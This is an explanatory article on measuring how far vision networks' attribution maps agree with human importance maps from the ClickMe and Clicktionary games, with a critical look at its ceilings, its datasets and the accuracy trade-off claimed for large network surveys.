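# Scoring Vision Networks Against Human Judgements of Which Image Features Matter

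## How a network is scored against human judgements of relevance

Human feature alignment is a score that compares two maps of the same image. One map shows which parts people mark as important for recognising the object, and the other shows which parts are estimated to have influenced a neural network's answer. The score applies to vision networks, which take an image and return an answer about it, usually an object category. Most of them learn from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 object categories. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman trained a network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) on the 1.2 million training images in ImageNet's 2013 edition.

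Accuracy on ImageNet measures only whether an answer is right, and two observers can give the same right answer for different reasons. A person may recognise a shovel by its blade, while a network may answer "shovel" because of the soil and grass around it. Such a network will do badly on a shovel in a shop window. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, divide an observer's strategy into where the important parts of an image are and how the observer uses them to reach a decision. Human feature alignment deals only with the "where", and they point out that two observers who pick out the same regions may still use them differently.

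"Alignment" here means agreement with human vision, not with human values, the word's other common meaning in AI research.

### Two meanings of "feature"

In "human feature alignment", a feature is a part of the image, such as a hare's ear. Researchers who study the inside of networks usually mean a visual pattern that a unit or group of units responds to. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, for example, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) expect each unit in a late layer to respond to some pattern within the patch of image that feeds it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) also uses this second sense, in an experiment where people describe a network's features in their own words.

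A network's internal representation of an image is the pattern of activity that the image produces in the network's layers. Researchers can compare these representations with human ones directly. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) builds a table for each system that records how differently the system responds to each pair of images. It then measures agreement as the rank correlation between a network layer's table and a table from brain recordings or human similarity judgements. Human feature alignment instead compares locations within an image, which these tables do not record.

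### The two maps

A human importance map shows how often people marked each place in an image as important for recognising the object. The marks come from online games, and each map averages the marks of everyone who played with that image.

An attribution map, often called a saliency map, estimates how much each part of the image influenced the network's answer. There are many procedures for computing one, based on different ideas of influence, and four of them recur in this literature.

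Simonyan and colleagues use the gradient to measure each pixel's importance. They approximate the network's score for a category, $S_c$, near the given image by a linear function of the pixels, and take the size of each pixel's coefficient, $|\partial S_c/\partial I|$, as its importance. For colour images, they use the largest value among the colour channels. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. It does not necessarily mean that the pixel contributed a lot to the current score.

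In class activation mapping, Zhou and colleagues use networks whose last convolutional layer feeds the output through a simple spatial pooling step. If $f_k(x,y)$ is the activity of unit $k$ at location $(x,y)$ and $w_k^c$ is its weight for category $c$, the map is $M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$, and its values add up to the category score. The map's grid is coarse, 14 by 14 in two of their three main networks, and they stretch it to the size of the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a related method, Grad-CAM, which takes its weights from averaged gradients and keeps only positive contributions.

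**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, described in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), starts from the output score and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. In the paper's basic example, each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it, and the total stays constant from layer to layer. The paper defines the method by constraints such as this constant total, so several rules qualify and can produce different maps.

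Transformers are networks whose layers mix information between pieces of the input according to attention weights. **Attention rollout**, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) devised on text in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, averages each layer's weights, adds a term for the information that bypasses attention, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. They urge caution because the calculation simplifies a good deal.

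For images, the pieces are square patches. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that the rollout map for an image is not specific to a category, so it estimates what reached the network's final summary of the image, regardless of which category scored highest. Rollout also leaves out anything the layers do to the information besides moving it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how information is exchanged through attention, not of exactly how the network's internal states change.

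The score describes a network together with an attribution method, and the choice of method can decide the result. In *Aligning human and machine vision*, the supplement to their 2022 paper, Fel, Felipe and colleagues compared two versions of one vision transformer, one with ordinary training and one with extra training to match human maps. With gradients, the ordinary version scored 28.7% and the version with extra training scored 72.6%. With attention rollout, their correlations with the human maps were 0.393 and 0.38, so the ordinary version was slightly ahead.

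Fel and colleagues used the gradient for their main comparison because they could apply it efficiently to all 84 networks without settings specific to each. The gradient sometimes needs adapting. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) scored networks that receive a compressed code instead of an image. To keep the compression stage from dominating the result, they carried the gradient back to the pixels through the decoder, which turns codes into images.

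### From two maps to one number

The calculation has three steps. For each image, take the Spearman correlation between the human importance map and the attribution map. Average these correlations over all images. Divide the average by the human ceiling, which is the agreement between two groups of people:

$$\text{human feature alignment}=\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(h_i,a_i)}{\rho_{\text{human}}}$$

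Here $h_i$ is the human map and $a_i$ the attribution map for image $i$, and $N$ is the number of images. Fel and colleagues provide notebooks on their project page that anyone can use to score their own network.

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the values. It is 1 when two maps put all places in the same order, −1 when the orders are exactly reversed, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a photograph of a hare consists of just six patches, and 6 is the rank of the most important one:

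| Patch | Human rank | Network rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ears | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Muzzle | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Back | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Feet | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grass | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18. With $n$ patches and no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 18}{6\times 35}\approx 0.49$$

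With a ceiling of 0.66, the value that Fel and colleagues use, this image comes out at 0.49/0.66, or 74%.

Six patches are too few to support a conclusion, since roughly one random ordering in six would score at least as well. This is one reason to average over many images. Ranks also omit the size of differences. If people had marked the eyes a hundred times as often as the ears, the human column would look the same. Every rank carries equal weight, so in a real photograph, where the object may fill a small part of the frame, the order of background patches can affect the result as much as the order of the parts that people care about.

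### The ceiling is a choice

People disagree about which parts of an image matter, so nobody should expect a network to correlate perfectly with their average. Dividing the network's score by human agreement corrects for this. Neuroscientists do the same when they test models against brain scans, and they call the limit the noise ceiling. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) note in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* that the bound they study is one of many possible definitions. The limit for importance maps can also be defined in more than one way.

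*Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018), the study behind the largest set of human importance maps, compared the maps of two individual players at a time. After blurring the maps, it found an average correlation of 0.58 across 10,000 images. Fel and colleagues instead split the participants at random into two groups, correlated the groups' average maps, and repeated this 1,000 times to get 0.66. We would expect a higher figure from this method, because averages over several people are less noisy than one person's clicks.

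But the network's map meets the average of all participants, and that average is steadier than the average of either half. In brain imaging, Lage-Castellanos and colleagues adjust a split-half correlation for exactly this reason. The usual adjustment is the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of the full group from the correlation $r$ between its halves:

$$r_{\text{full}}=\frac{2r}{1+r}=\frac{2\times 0.66}{1.66}\approx 0.80$$

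The formula is only an approximation for rank correlations, but *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* has already used it on them. Applying it here lowers every published score by about a sixth. For example, a network reported at 38% has a mean correlation of about 0.25 with the human maps, so its score falls to about 32% (0.25 divided by 0.80).

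The metamer study and *From sound to source*, which compares people and models on everyday sounds, both set the ceiling at the geometric mean of the reliabilities of the two quantities being correlated. A gradient map is identical every time it is computed, so its reliability is 1. With a reliability of 0.80 for the human judgements, the ceiling is the square root of 0.80, or about 0.89.

| Ceiling | Value | Score at a mean correlation of 0.25 |
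|---|---|---|
| Two single players (Linsley and colleagues) | 0.58 | 43% |
| Two halves of the participants (Fel and colleagues) | 0.66 | 38% |
| Full group, by Spearman–Brown | 0.80 | 32% |
| Geometric mean, with a noiseless network map | 0.89 | 28% |

*Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* also squares the ratio, after the Spearman–Brown correction, to report it as a percentage of variance explained. The same network would then score about 10%.

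None of this changes the networks' ranking, because every score is divided by the same constant. It matters when someone reads the percentage as a distance from human vision. Chang Ortega and colleagues accurately describe a score of 1 as the human ceiling "by construction", but a network can score higher than 1. By the reasoning behind the last row of the table, a network whose maps matched the average from an unlimited number of people could correlate at about 0.89 with the measured average, and would score around 135% against the ceiling of 0.66.

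A map drawn for the wrong picture can score well above zero. When Linsley and colleagues correlated two players' maps for two different, randomly chosen images, the average correlation was 0.18, or 31% of their own ceiling. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to sit near the middle, which probably accounts for much of this. The 31% comes from single players and does not carry over exactly to averaged maps, but a score of 30% or so is still weaker evidence of shared strategy than it sounds.

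### Plausibility and faithfulness

What we can conclude from a network's high score depends on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. An attribution map is plausible to the extent that it matches what people find relevant, and faithful to the extent that it reflects what the network computes.

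An explanation can seem plausible to people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who see sensible-looking highlights trust the right answers more and do better at their task, but the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. From this and similar cases, Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because they would already have to understand the model, in which case they would not need the explanation.

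Human feature alignment measures plausibility, since it is a correlation with human judgements, but it does not measure faithfulness. An attribution method that ignored the network and drew a bright spot on the face of any animal in the picture would raise every network's score on animal photographs, even if the network were untrained. Real attribution methods do depend on the network, some more than others, but the score does not measure how much. So a low score could mean that the network uses different parts of the image than people do, or that the attribution map is wrong about which parts the network uses.

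Evidence on faithfulness has to come from other tests, such as erasing the highlighted parts and checking whether the answer changes. These tests are proxies with their own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will prove strictly faithful, and call for measuring degrees of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and inputs.

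The gradient of a category score depends only on how that score changes with the pixels. Two networks with quite different layers, and so different internal representations, would have identical gradient maps if they computed the same category scores for every image, and would get the same human feature alignment score. "Directly" is therefore too strong when Chang Ortega and colleagues write that the comparison shows which visual evidence a model uses, "directly probing the spatial structure of learned representations".

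## Online games in which people mark the parts that matter

Almost all human importance maps for ImageNet come from two games that researchers at Brown University put online. In the earlier one, Clicktionary, one player uncovers a photograph bit by bit while their partner tries to name the object in it. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues described it in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017). They took the idea from Peekaboom, an older game with the same two roles, and tightened the rules so that the uncovered parts would show what people consider important.

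### A round of Clicktionary

Players meet in a virtual waiting room, and the game pairs them for 110 images, which takes about 20 minutes. One player is the teacher and the other is the student, and they swap roles after every image. The teacher sees the whole 300-by-300-pixel photograph, while the student sees a blank canvas and a text box.

The teacher clicks on an informative part of the picture and drags the mouse as if painting. Patches of 18 by 18 pixels, each covering about 0.4% of the picture, appear one after another under the cursor and on the student's canvas. The student types guesses until one is right, and "dog" is enough for a border collie. A pair's score is the number of patches it needed, so lower is better, and skipping an image adds 100 to the score. The average score of the ten best teams stays on the screen throughout.

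Several rules discourage the teacher from scattering patches over the whole picture, or from tracing the object's outline so that the student can guess from the shape of the trail, since neither tactic would reveal which parts matter. Once the teacher has clicked, patches appear at random intervals of 50 to 300 milliseconds until the student recognises the object, so the teacher cannot pause or speed up. Each patch must fall within the radius of the one before it, which prevents jumping around the image. Unlike in Peekaboom, players cannot send each other hints. The student's canvas starts out blank because a blurred picture would give away the general scene.

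The importance map for an image is the average number of patches that pairs placed on each pixel. Linsley and colleagues ran the game with 46 participants and then with 14 others. Each group played a different set of 100 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers reserve for testing networks. The larger group saw categories such as bald eagles and school buses, while the smaller group saw categories that were hard for the network VGG16, such as sunglasses and night snakes.

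People agreed closely on what to mark, with a mean split-half correlation of 0.88 in the larger group and 0.79 in the smaller one. The 0.79 is impressive because the smaller group had only 14 people, or seven pairs.

Both groups also played the same ten images from an earlier study, and their maps for these images correlated at only 0.55. If the ten images were like the others, the Spearman–Brown formula would predict a correlation of about 0.9. The images may have been harder to agree on, or the two groups may have played differently, but ten images are too few to tell which.

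### The first comparison with a network

Linsley and colleagues then compared the Clicktionary maps with attribution maps from VGG16, a popular convolutional network. They used three attribution methods:

| Attribution method | Correlation with Clicktionary maps |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.33 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.03 |
| Class activation mapping | 0.10 (46 players), 0.06 (14 players) |

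Only the correlation for relevance propagation was distinguishable from zero. Class activation mapping needs a special final layer, which Linsley and colleagues trained on 150,000 images. The method did badly even though they kept the version whose maps correlated best with the human ones.

They concluded that people and networks use different visual strategies. All the correlations are far below the agreement among people, but the size of the gap already depended on the attribution method. Dividing the correlations by the larger group's agreement of 0.88 gives the same network a score of about 38% with relevance propagation and 3% with the sensitivity analysis.

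*MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa et al., 2025) later found the same dependence in a larger study of 11 network designs and 12 attribution methods. Switching attribution methods changed a network's maps more than training a separate copy of the network did.

### ClickMe replaces the student with a network

Clicktionary needs two people online at the same time, and Linsley and colleagues could not extend it beyond a few hundred images. They solved this with ClickMe, a one-player game in which a network replaces the student. According to Fel and colleagues, the network was again VGG16.

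The player sees a photograph with its category written above it and paints the parts most informative for recognising that category. Each painted patch measures 14 by 14 pixels on the player's screen, but the network receives 21 by 21 pixels at the same spot, which keeps the rounds short. A round ends when the right category is among the network's five best guesses, or after seven seconds. The points depend on the time left, and a player who runs out of time gets none. Linsley and colleagues used a network to make the game fun and to discourage random clicking, though they could have used a random timer instead.

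The game ran from February to September 2017 and included 25 contests in which the best players won gift cards. The 1,235 players averaged 380 images each and produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images.

| | Clicktionary | ClickMe |
|---|---|---|
| Who must recognise the object | Another person | VGG16 |
| Participants | 46 and 14 | 1,235 |
| ImageNet images | 200 | 196,499 |
| Maps per image | About 23 and 7 | About 2.4 |
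| Agreement among people | 0.88 and 0.79 (between halves) | 0.58 (between two players) |

The ClickMe paper reports in its main text that 47% of rounds timed out, but in its appendix that the network recognised 47% of images. The two figures cannot both be exact, but either way the network failed to recognise the object in about half of the rounds. The dataset keeps the maps from those rounds. That is reasonable for a record of what people consider important, but no person or network confirmed that the parts marked in those maps were enough to recognise the object.

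The small number of maps per image is a more serious weakness. It also explains why Fel and colleagues got a split-half agreement of 0.66, only slightly above the 0.58 for two single players: with two or three maps per image, each half often contains just one. The general form of the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over $k$ players from the correlation $r$ between two of them:

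$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}=\frac{2.4\times 0.58}{1+1.4\times 0.58}\approx 0.77$$

The same reasoning gives 0.94 and 0.88 for the two Clicktionary groups. Fel and colleagues also consider Clicktionary the more reliable of the two datasets, despite its size.

### Testing the maps with flashed images

If players mark the parts that matter, other people should be able to recognise the object from those parts alone. Linsley and colleagues tested this with 120 people recruited online. The participants looked at 40 photographs of animals and 40 of household objects such as couches and umbrellas, and pressed one of two keys to say whether each showed an animal. Each photograph appeared for 400 milliseconds, and they had to answer within 550 milliseconds of its onset. Vision researchers use such tight deadlines to limit feedback processing in the brain.

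Most photographs were partly hidden by noise. A program chose which part to show by starting at the pixel that the map ranked highest and growing a region outwards, favouring pixels with high values. It stopped when it had uncovered a set share of the important pixels, from 1% to 100%. The uncovered region was always in the centre of the picture, so nobody had to search for it.

Half of the participants saw regions from ClickMe maps, and the other half saw regions from Salicon, a collection of visual salience maps. Salience maps record what draws people's attention when they look at a picture without a task. The two kinds of map had the same number of pixels for each image.

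With ClickMe maps, people reached their best accuracy when they could see 40% of the marked features, which was 6% of the image. With the salience maps, they did not reach it until the full image was visible.

So the marked parts are enough for fast recognition, at least for telling animals from furniture. But salience is a weak comparison, because the most eye-catching spot in a picture may not be on the animal. Uncovering random parts of the object would have been a harder comparison and would have shown whether it matters which parts people mark.

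The photographs also came from COCO rather than ImageNet, and from the same eight categories as a third, smaller round of Clicktionary. The experiment therefore supports marking as a method but did not test the ImageNet maps that later studies use.

### Did players adapt to the network?

VGG16 was the partner in the game and one of the networks that researchers later scored against the maps. If players had learned what helps VGG16, their maps would partly describe the network instead of human vision.

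Linsley and colleagues give four reasons to think that this did not happen:

- Players averaged 380 rounds, fewer than the 1,000 categories, so they had little chance to learn what worked for each category.
- Players did not know how the network saw the parts they had marked.
- The 200 most frequent players succeeded in 53.64% of rounds in the first half of their games and 53.61% in the second half.
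- The same players succeeded in 49.30% of their first ten rounds and 52.20% of their next ten, a difference that chance could explain.

The unchanged success rate over hundreds of rounds is good evidence. The argument from the number of categories is weaker, because a player could learn a trick that works for all of them, such as covering as much of the object as possible. Success rates also don't measure where people clicked, so comparing the same players' early and late maps would have been a more direct test.

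Comparing ClickMe with Clicktionary, where the partner was a human instead of a network, helps show whether the network partner influenced which parts people marked. On ten images that people played in both games, the ClickMe and Clicktionary maps correlated at 0.59, about as well as the maps from the two Clicktionary groups did with each other. The sample is tiny, but it would probably have revealed a strong effect of the network partner.

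VGG16 does influence the maps, because a round stops when the network recognises the object. The map of an easy image therefore contains only the first parts the player chose, while the map of a hard image records seven seconds of painting. Two images can end up with quite different maps even when people have identical priorities for both.

### Different players and shared habits

Efficient and inefficient pairs marked different parts. Linsley and colleagues divided the Clicktionary pairs by the number of patches they needed and found that the efficient pairs' maps had sharper peaks. In the larger group, kurtosis, which is high when a few values stand far above the rest, was 49.5 for efficient pairs and 34.5 for inefficient pairs. In the smaller group, it was 20.3 for efficient pairs and 9.7 for inefficient pairs.

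Efficient pairs also agreed more with one another than the other pairs did, at 0.94 against 0.89 in the larger group and 0.92 against 0.84 in the smaller one. All four figures are higher than the agreement among all pairs together, which is surprising because averages over fewer pairs should be noisier. The two kinds of pair may follow different strategies, so that mixing them lowers the agreement. This is only a guess, since the smaller group had seven pairs, but if it is right, an average map blends several strategies and may not match any one person's.

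Nearly all ClickMe players share some habits. They almost always mark an animal's face, even on snakes, where it is not prominent. On vehicles and other objects, they favour the front, with its engine, cockpit or wheels.

The average of all ClickMe maps is also brightest in the middle, where the objects tend to be. Half of the 84 networks that Fel and colleagues later tested agreed with the individual maps no better than this one average map did when it was used for every image.

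Fine detail in the maps is also unreliable. Fel and colleagues call the human data an approximation that is not precise at the pixel level. Before comparing two players' maps, Linsley and colleagues blurred them with a filter 49 pixels wide, about a fifth of the image's width. At that resolution, a network that relied on an animal's eye could look much the same as one that relied on its muzzle.

### Marking a part is not the same as using it

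A ClickMe player already knows the category, can see the whole photograph and has seconds to decide. The player judges which parts would help someone else, and people may be wrong about what their own vision relies on. People may recognise a snake at a glance by its coiled body, even though they mark its head when asked which parts are important.

Researchers describe the maps sometimes as showing the features people think are important and sometimes as showing the features people use. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) write in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the maps highlight features that people "thought were important". In an interview with The American Bazaar (2025), Jay Gopal, who leads the current version of the game, spoke of which part of an image people "think is important". In the same interview, Thomas Serre, who heads the laboratory,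 spoke of the features "used by human observers when recognizing objects".

Gopal's wording fits what the game collects, but others make stronger claims about the maps. Chang Ortega and colleagues call them "a direct measure of the visual evidence humans rely on", and *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) assumes that they are the ground truth.

The Bubbles method identifies which parts of an image matter without asking people for their opinion. People view an image through small, randomly placed openings over many trials, and researchers work out which openings go with correct answers. Muzellec and colleagues used this method in an experiment where people saw an image for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects. They compared the results with a simpler mask that removed only the background.

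With the background removed, people were right 93% of the time. But they often found different images easy or hard, and the correlation with their accuracy on the intact images was only 0.38. Masks based on Bubbles gave a lower accuracy of 83% but a higher correlation of 0.56. Parts can therefore be sufficient for recognition even if people don't rely on them when they see the full picture. The flashed-image test of ClickMe measured accuracy, so it can only show that the marked parts are sufficient.

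Bubbles is too slow to replace the games. Muzellec and colleagues needed about 36,000 Bubbles trials for 40 images, or 900 per image, compared with 2.4 rounds per image in ClickMe. They needed about 10,000 more trials to test the resulting Bubbles masks.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the marked maps relate to behaviour. Fel and colleagues gave networks and people partly hidden images and measured how similarly they performed. Among networks without extra training on human maps, this similarity correlated at 0.51 with the networks' ClickMe scores. Its correlation with their Clicktionary scores was 0.21, which is not distinguishable from zero. This is surprising because the partly hidden images were made from Clicktionary's maps.

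### Does ClickMe include ImageNet validation images?

Most networks learn from ImageNet's training set, so scoring them on photographs they have not seen requires maps of validation images. The two main papers seem to disagree about whether such maps exist. Linsley and colleagues wrote in 2018 that ClickMe did not include the validation set. Fel and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the 196,499 images came from both the training and validation sets, and they used only maps of validation images to score networks.

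The numbers in the 2018 paper favour its own account. It describes the 196,499 images as part of a collection of 1,281,167, which is exactly the size of ImageNet's training set. But the same paper mentions that the game incorporated all the images from Clicktionary, 200 of which are validation images. (Its appendix mentions only ten shared images.)

The 196,499 images are most likely all training images. Players probably also marked a separate set of validation images, which Fel and colleagues included in their description but not in their count. The laboratory's documentation, Serre Lab's *Training*, fits this reading, since it offers a "ClickMe training set" as a separate download. If so, the published scores come from photographs outside the training set, though Fel and colleagues do not state how many.

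### The new version of ClickMe

Serre's laboratory has since relaunched the game. By January 2025 it had thousands of players, according to the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Community Spotlight* (2025). Gopal told The American Bazaar that the team aims to collect many maps for every ImageNet image, so that it can average them and check whether people agree. The new version also covers other image collections.

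Serre estimated that players could make around 10 million annotations. If these were all complete maps spread evenly over ImageNet's training set, each image would have about eight. By the formula above, the reliability of each image's averaged map would rise from about 0.77 to 0.92.

The prizes reward players for making more maps, but more maps will not help if players mark carelessly. Brown University's *What is ClickMe?* lists weekly prizes of $10 to $50 for the top ten players, who need at least a million points to qualify. A player's hundredth map each day earns a bonus of 50,000 points. Gopal said the team keeps looking for new ways to make sure winners play fairly.

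The wording of the task may also affect which parts players choose. NSF's *Training AI to see more like humans* describes players choosing the parts they believe are most informative "for the AI to recognize", and encourages them to think strategically. Someone who takes this literally will try to guess which parts would help a machine, so the risk that players adapt to the network is a bigger concern than it was in 2017.

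Published scores still depend on the original ClickMe maps. Linsley and colleagues used them to compare hundreds of networks in 2025, and Chang Ortega and colleagues used the 2018 dataset as their benchmark in May 2026.

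## Scores across many networks

In 2022, Fel and colleagues scored 84 networks against the maps from ClickMe and Clicktionary. They concluded that as networks get better at naming objects, the parts of an image they rely on are less like the parts people consider important. A larger survey in 2025 came to a similar conclusion. The most accurate networks do score low, but it is less clear that accuracy is the cause, or that the low scores reflect a change in how networks use the image.

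### The 2022 survey

The 84 networks covered the main designs of the time:

- 50 convolutional networks that learned from ImageNet alone
- 6 convolutional networks that also learned from other images
- 10 vision transformers
- 6 convolutional networks that first learned from images without labels
- 13 networks with training that makes them robust to noise or to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause a wrong answer

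The group sizes add up to 85, so one network may belong to two groups. Fel and colleagues scored the networks with gradient maps and a ceiling of 0.66, using the weights that each network's developers had released.

The best score was 38%, from a convolutional network called DenseNet121. ConvNext, the most accurate network in the survey, named 85.8% of ImageNet images correctly but scored only 22%. BagNet33 also scored 22%, with an accuracy of 63%. It is a deliberately limited design that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, ignoring how the patches are arranged.

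Compared with the human maps, the networks' maps included more of the surroundings.

The Clicktionary maps gave similar results. Fel and colleagues report in their supplement that the ClickMe and Clicktionary scores correlated at 0.77 among networks without extra training on human maps. A network's rank therefore depends only moderately on which game the human maps come from. But both scores use the same kind of gradient map, so any fault in the gradients would affect both. Fel and colleagues also found the pattern in their experiment with partly hidden images.

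### A frontier always slopes down

Fel and colleagues plotted each network's score against its accuracy and drew the Pareto frontier. A network is on the frontier if no other network beats it on both accuracy and score. DenseNet121, with the highest score, is at one end, and ConvNext, with the highest accuracy, is at the other. The researchers describe the relationship between score and accuracy as a trade-off.

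A Pareto frontier of accuracy and score slopes down even if the two are unrelated, because it excludes any network that has both lower accuracy and a lower score than another network.

We can also work out how many networks would be on the frontier in that case. List the networks from most to least accurate. The $k$-th network is on the frontier if its score beats all $k-1$ scores before it, which has a probability of $1/k$ when scores are unrelated to accuracy. The expected number on the frontier is therefore

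$$1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{84}\approx 5$$

Five networks descending neatly from high score to high accuracy are what we would expect from chance alone.

The frontier is still a fair summary of the networks that existed in 2022, since none combined ConvNext's accuracy with DenseNet121's score. To show that greater accuracy reduces alignment, we would need a negative correlation across all the networks, or a comparison of networks that differ in little else. Fel and colleagues rely instead on the frontier and on individual examples. They also limit the claim to networks more accurate than DenseNet121. Below that accuracy, their examples show the opposite pattern, since BagNet33 is less accurate and less aligned than DenseNet121.

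### One fixed map does as well as half of the networks

Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than the average ClickMe map, which Fel and colleagues used as a control. That map is the same for every image, so it contains no information about any particular one.

The other 42 networks may still use the object. A gradient map may highlight a hare's ears correctly and still score lower than the average map, because it also has high values scattered across the background and every rank counts equally. However, the result means that a network's score can depend on how central its maps are, whether or not it uses the same parts of the object as people do.

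A partial correlation could remove this effect. If $h$ is the human map, $a$ the attribution map and $c$ the average map, the agreement that remains after accounting for $c$ is

$$\rho_{ha\cdot c}=\frac{\rho_{ha}-\rho_{hc}\,\rho_{ac}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{hc}^2)(1-\rho_{ac}^2)}}$$

Suppose two networks' maps both correlate at 0.25 with the human maps, as DenseNet121's do, and the average map correlates at 0.20 with the human maps. If the first network's maps are quite central and correlate at 0.5 with the average map, its remaining agreement is 0.18. If the second network's maps correlate at only 0.1 with the average map, its remaining agreement is 0.24. The two networks have the same published score, although the second agrees more with people about the individual images.

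The published scores do not include this correction. The gap between 38% and 22% is large enough to take seriously, but a difference of two or three points is only weak evidence of which network relies on more human-like features.

### The 2025 survey

In 2025, Linsley and colleagues extended the comparison to hundreds of networks from PyTorch Image Models, a public library that covers about a decade of computer vision. All the networks finished their training on ImageNet, and the library implements them in a standard way, which makes them easier to compare.

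The survey also used a better measure of accuracy. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one label, so a network can be marked wrong for correctly naming another object in the photograph. Linsley and colleagues used a version with multiple labels per image, on which other researchers had tested five people. 111 networks, or 30% of the set, were about as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. The percentage implies a total of around 370 networks.

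Scores rose with accuracy up to a ResNet50 with adversarial training, then fell for more accurate networks. The captions call this network a Wide ResNet50, a version with more units per layer. Adversarial training means showing a network adversarial examples during training so that it learns to resist them.

There are two reasons to be careful about this turning point. First, it is the network with the highest score, and the highest point in any set of data has lower points on both sides. Second, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. If it also raises the score, adversarially trained networks will form a peak in the middle of the accuracy range. The peak would then reflect a training method rather than a level of accuracy at which networks start to use different features.

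### What "about 50% of the variance" means

Linsley and colleagues write that the best network captured about 50% of the variance in the human maps. But they describe their measure as a correlation, and the share of variance explained is the square of a correlation. They also do not mention dividing by a ceiling, as the 2022 survey did. The 50% could therefore mean several things:

| If 50% is ... | Mean correlation | Score with a ceiling of 0.66 | Variance explained |
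|---|---|---|---|
| the squared correlation | 0.71 | 107% | 50% |
| the correlation itself | 0.50 | 76% | 25% |
| the square of the normalised score | 0.47 | 71% | 22% |
| the normalised score | 0.33 | 50% | 11% |

The last reading is the most likely because it uses the same scale as the laboratory's earlier survey, and 50% is a plausible improvement on DenseNet121's 38%. The literal reading would put the network above the ceiling. If the last reading is right, the best network explained about a ninth of the variance in the human maps, not half.

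Even then, the 50% and the 38% are not directly comparable, because the 2025 survey smoothed the gradient maps. Smoothing can raise a correlation without any change in the network.

### Which design choices mattered

Linsley and colleagues also asked what distinguishes networks with high scores from those with low ones. They split the networks at the turning point and ran an analysis of variance on each group. The design choices included:

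- whether the network has transformer layers or convolutional layers
- its number of layers and parameters
- the size of the images it takes
- whether it first learned from a very large collection of images, or of images with text

Training data and training methods were related to the score in the less accurate group but not in the more accurate group. Linsley and colleagues conclude that the methods that made networks as accurate as people have also made them worse models of biology.

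The failure to find a relationship in the second result does not show that none exists, especially if the networks in a group are similar. Most highly accurate networks are large and were trained on huge datasets, so they may vary too little to reveal an effect. Developers also tend to change several things at once, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size, data and training in any survey of existing networks.

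### Robust networks beat the frontier

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, took a familiar design, ResNet50, and changed how it learns. Their networks are 1-Lipschitz, which means that the output can never change by more than the image does:

$$|f(x)-f(z)|\le\lVert x-z\rVert$$

for any two images $x$ and $z$. In an ordinary network, a change too small to see can swing the output from one category to another. The constraint limits how much effect such a change can have.

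They combined the constraint with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. For two categories, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,m-y f(x))\big]$$

Here $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the distributions of images in the first category ($y=1$) and the second ($y=-1$). Minimising the first two terms pushes the average outputs for the two categories apart. Because the network is 1-Lipschitz, the largest possible gap equals the minimum average distance needed to move the images of one category onto those of the other. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises images whose output is not on the correct side of zero by at least a margin $m$. For ImageNet, Serrurier and colleagues adapted the loss to 1,000 categories.

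The resulting ResNet50 reached 67% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75% for the ordinary version. A version with twice as many parameters reached 70%. Although neither new network was trained on human maps, both had human-alignment scores above the 2022 frontier and above that of a ResNet50 that Fel and colleagues had trained to match human maps.

The larger version was more accurate and better aligned than the smaller one. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a network can gain accuracy without losing alignment, at least at this level of accuracy.

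*Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis (Fel, 2024), presents a second way to align networks with people, by restricting which functions a network can learn instead of adding human maps to its training. The thesis links robustness, particularly in 1-Lipschitz networks, to explanations that agree with human ones.

### Why robust training might raise the score

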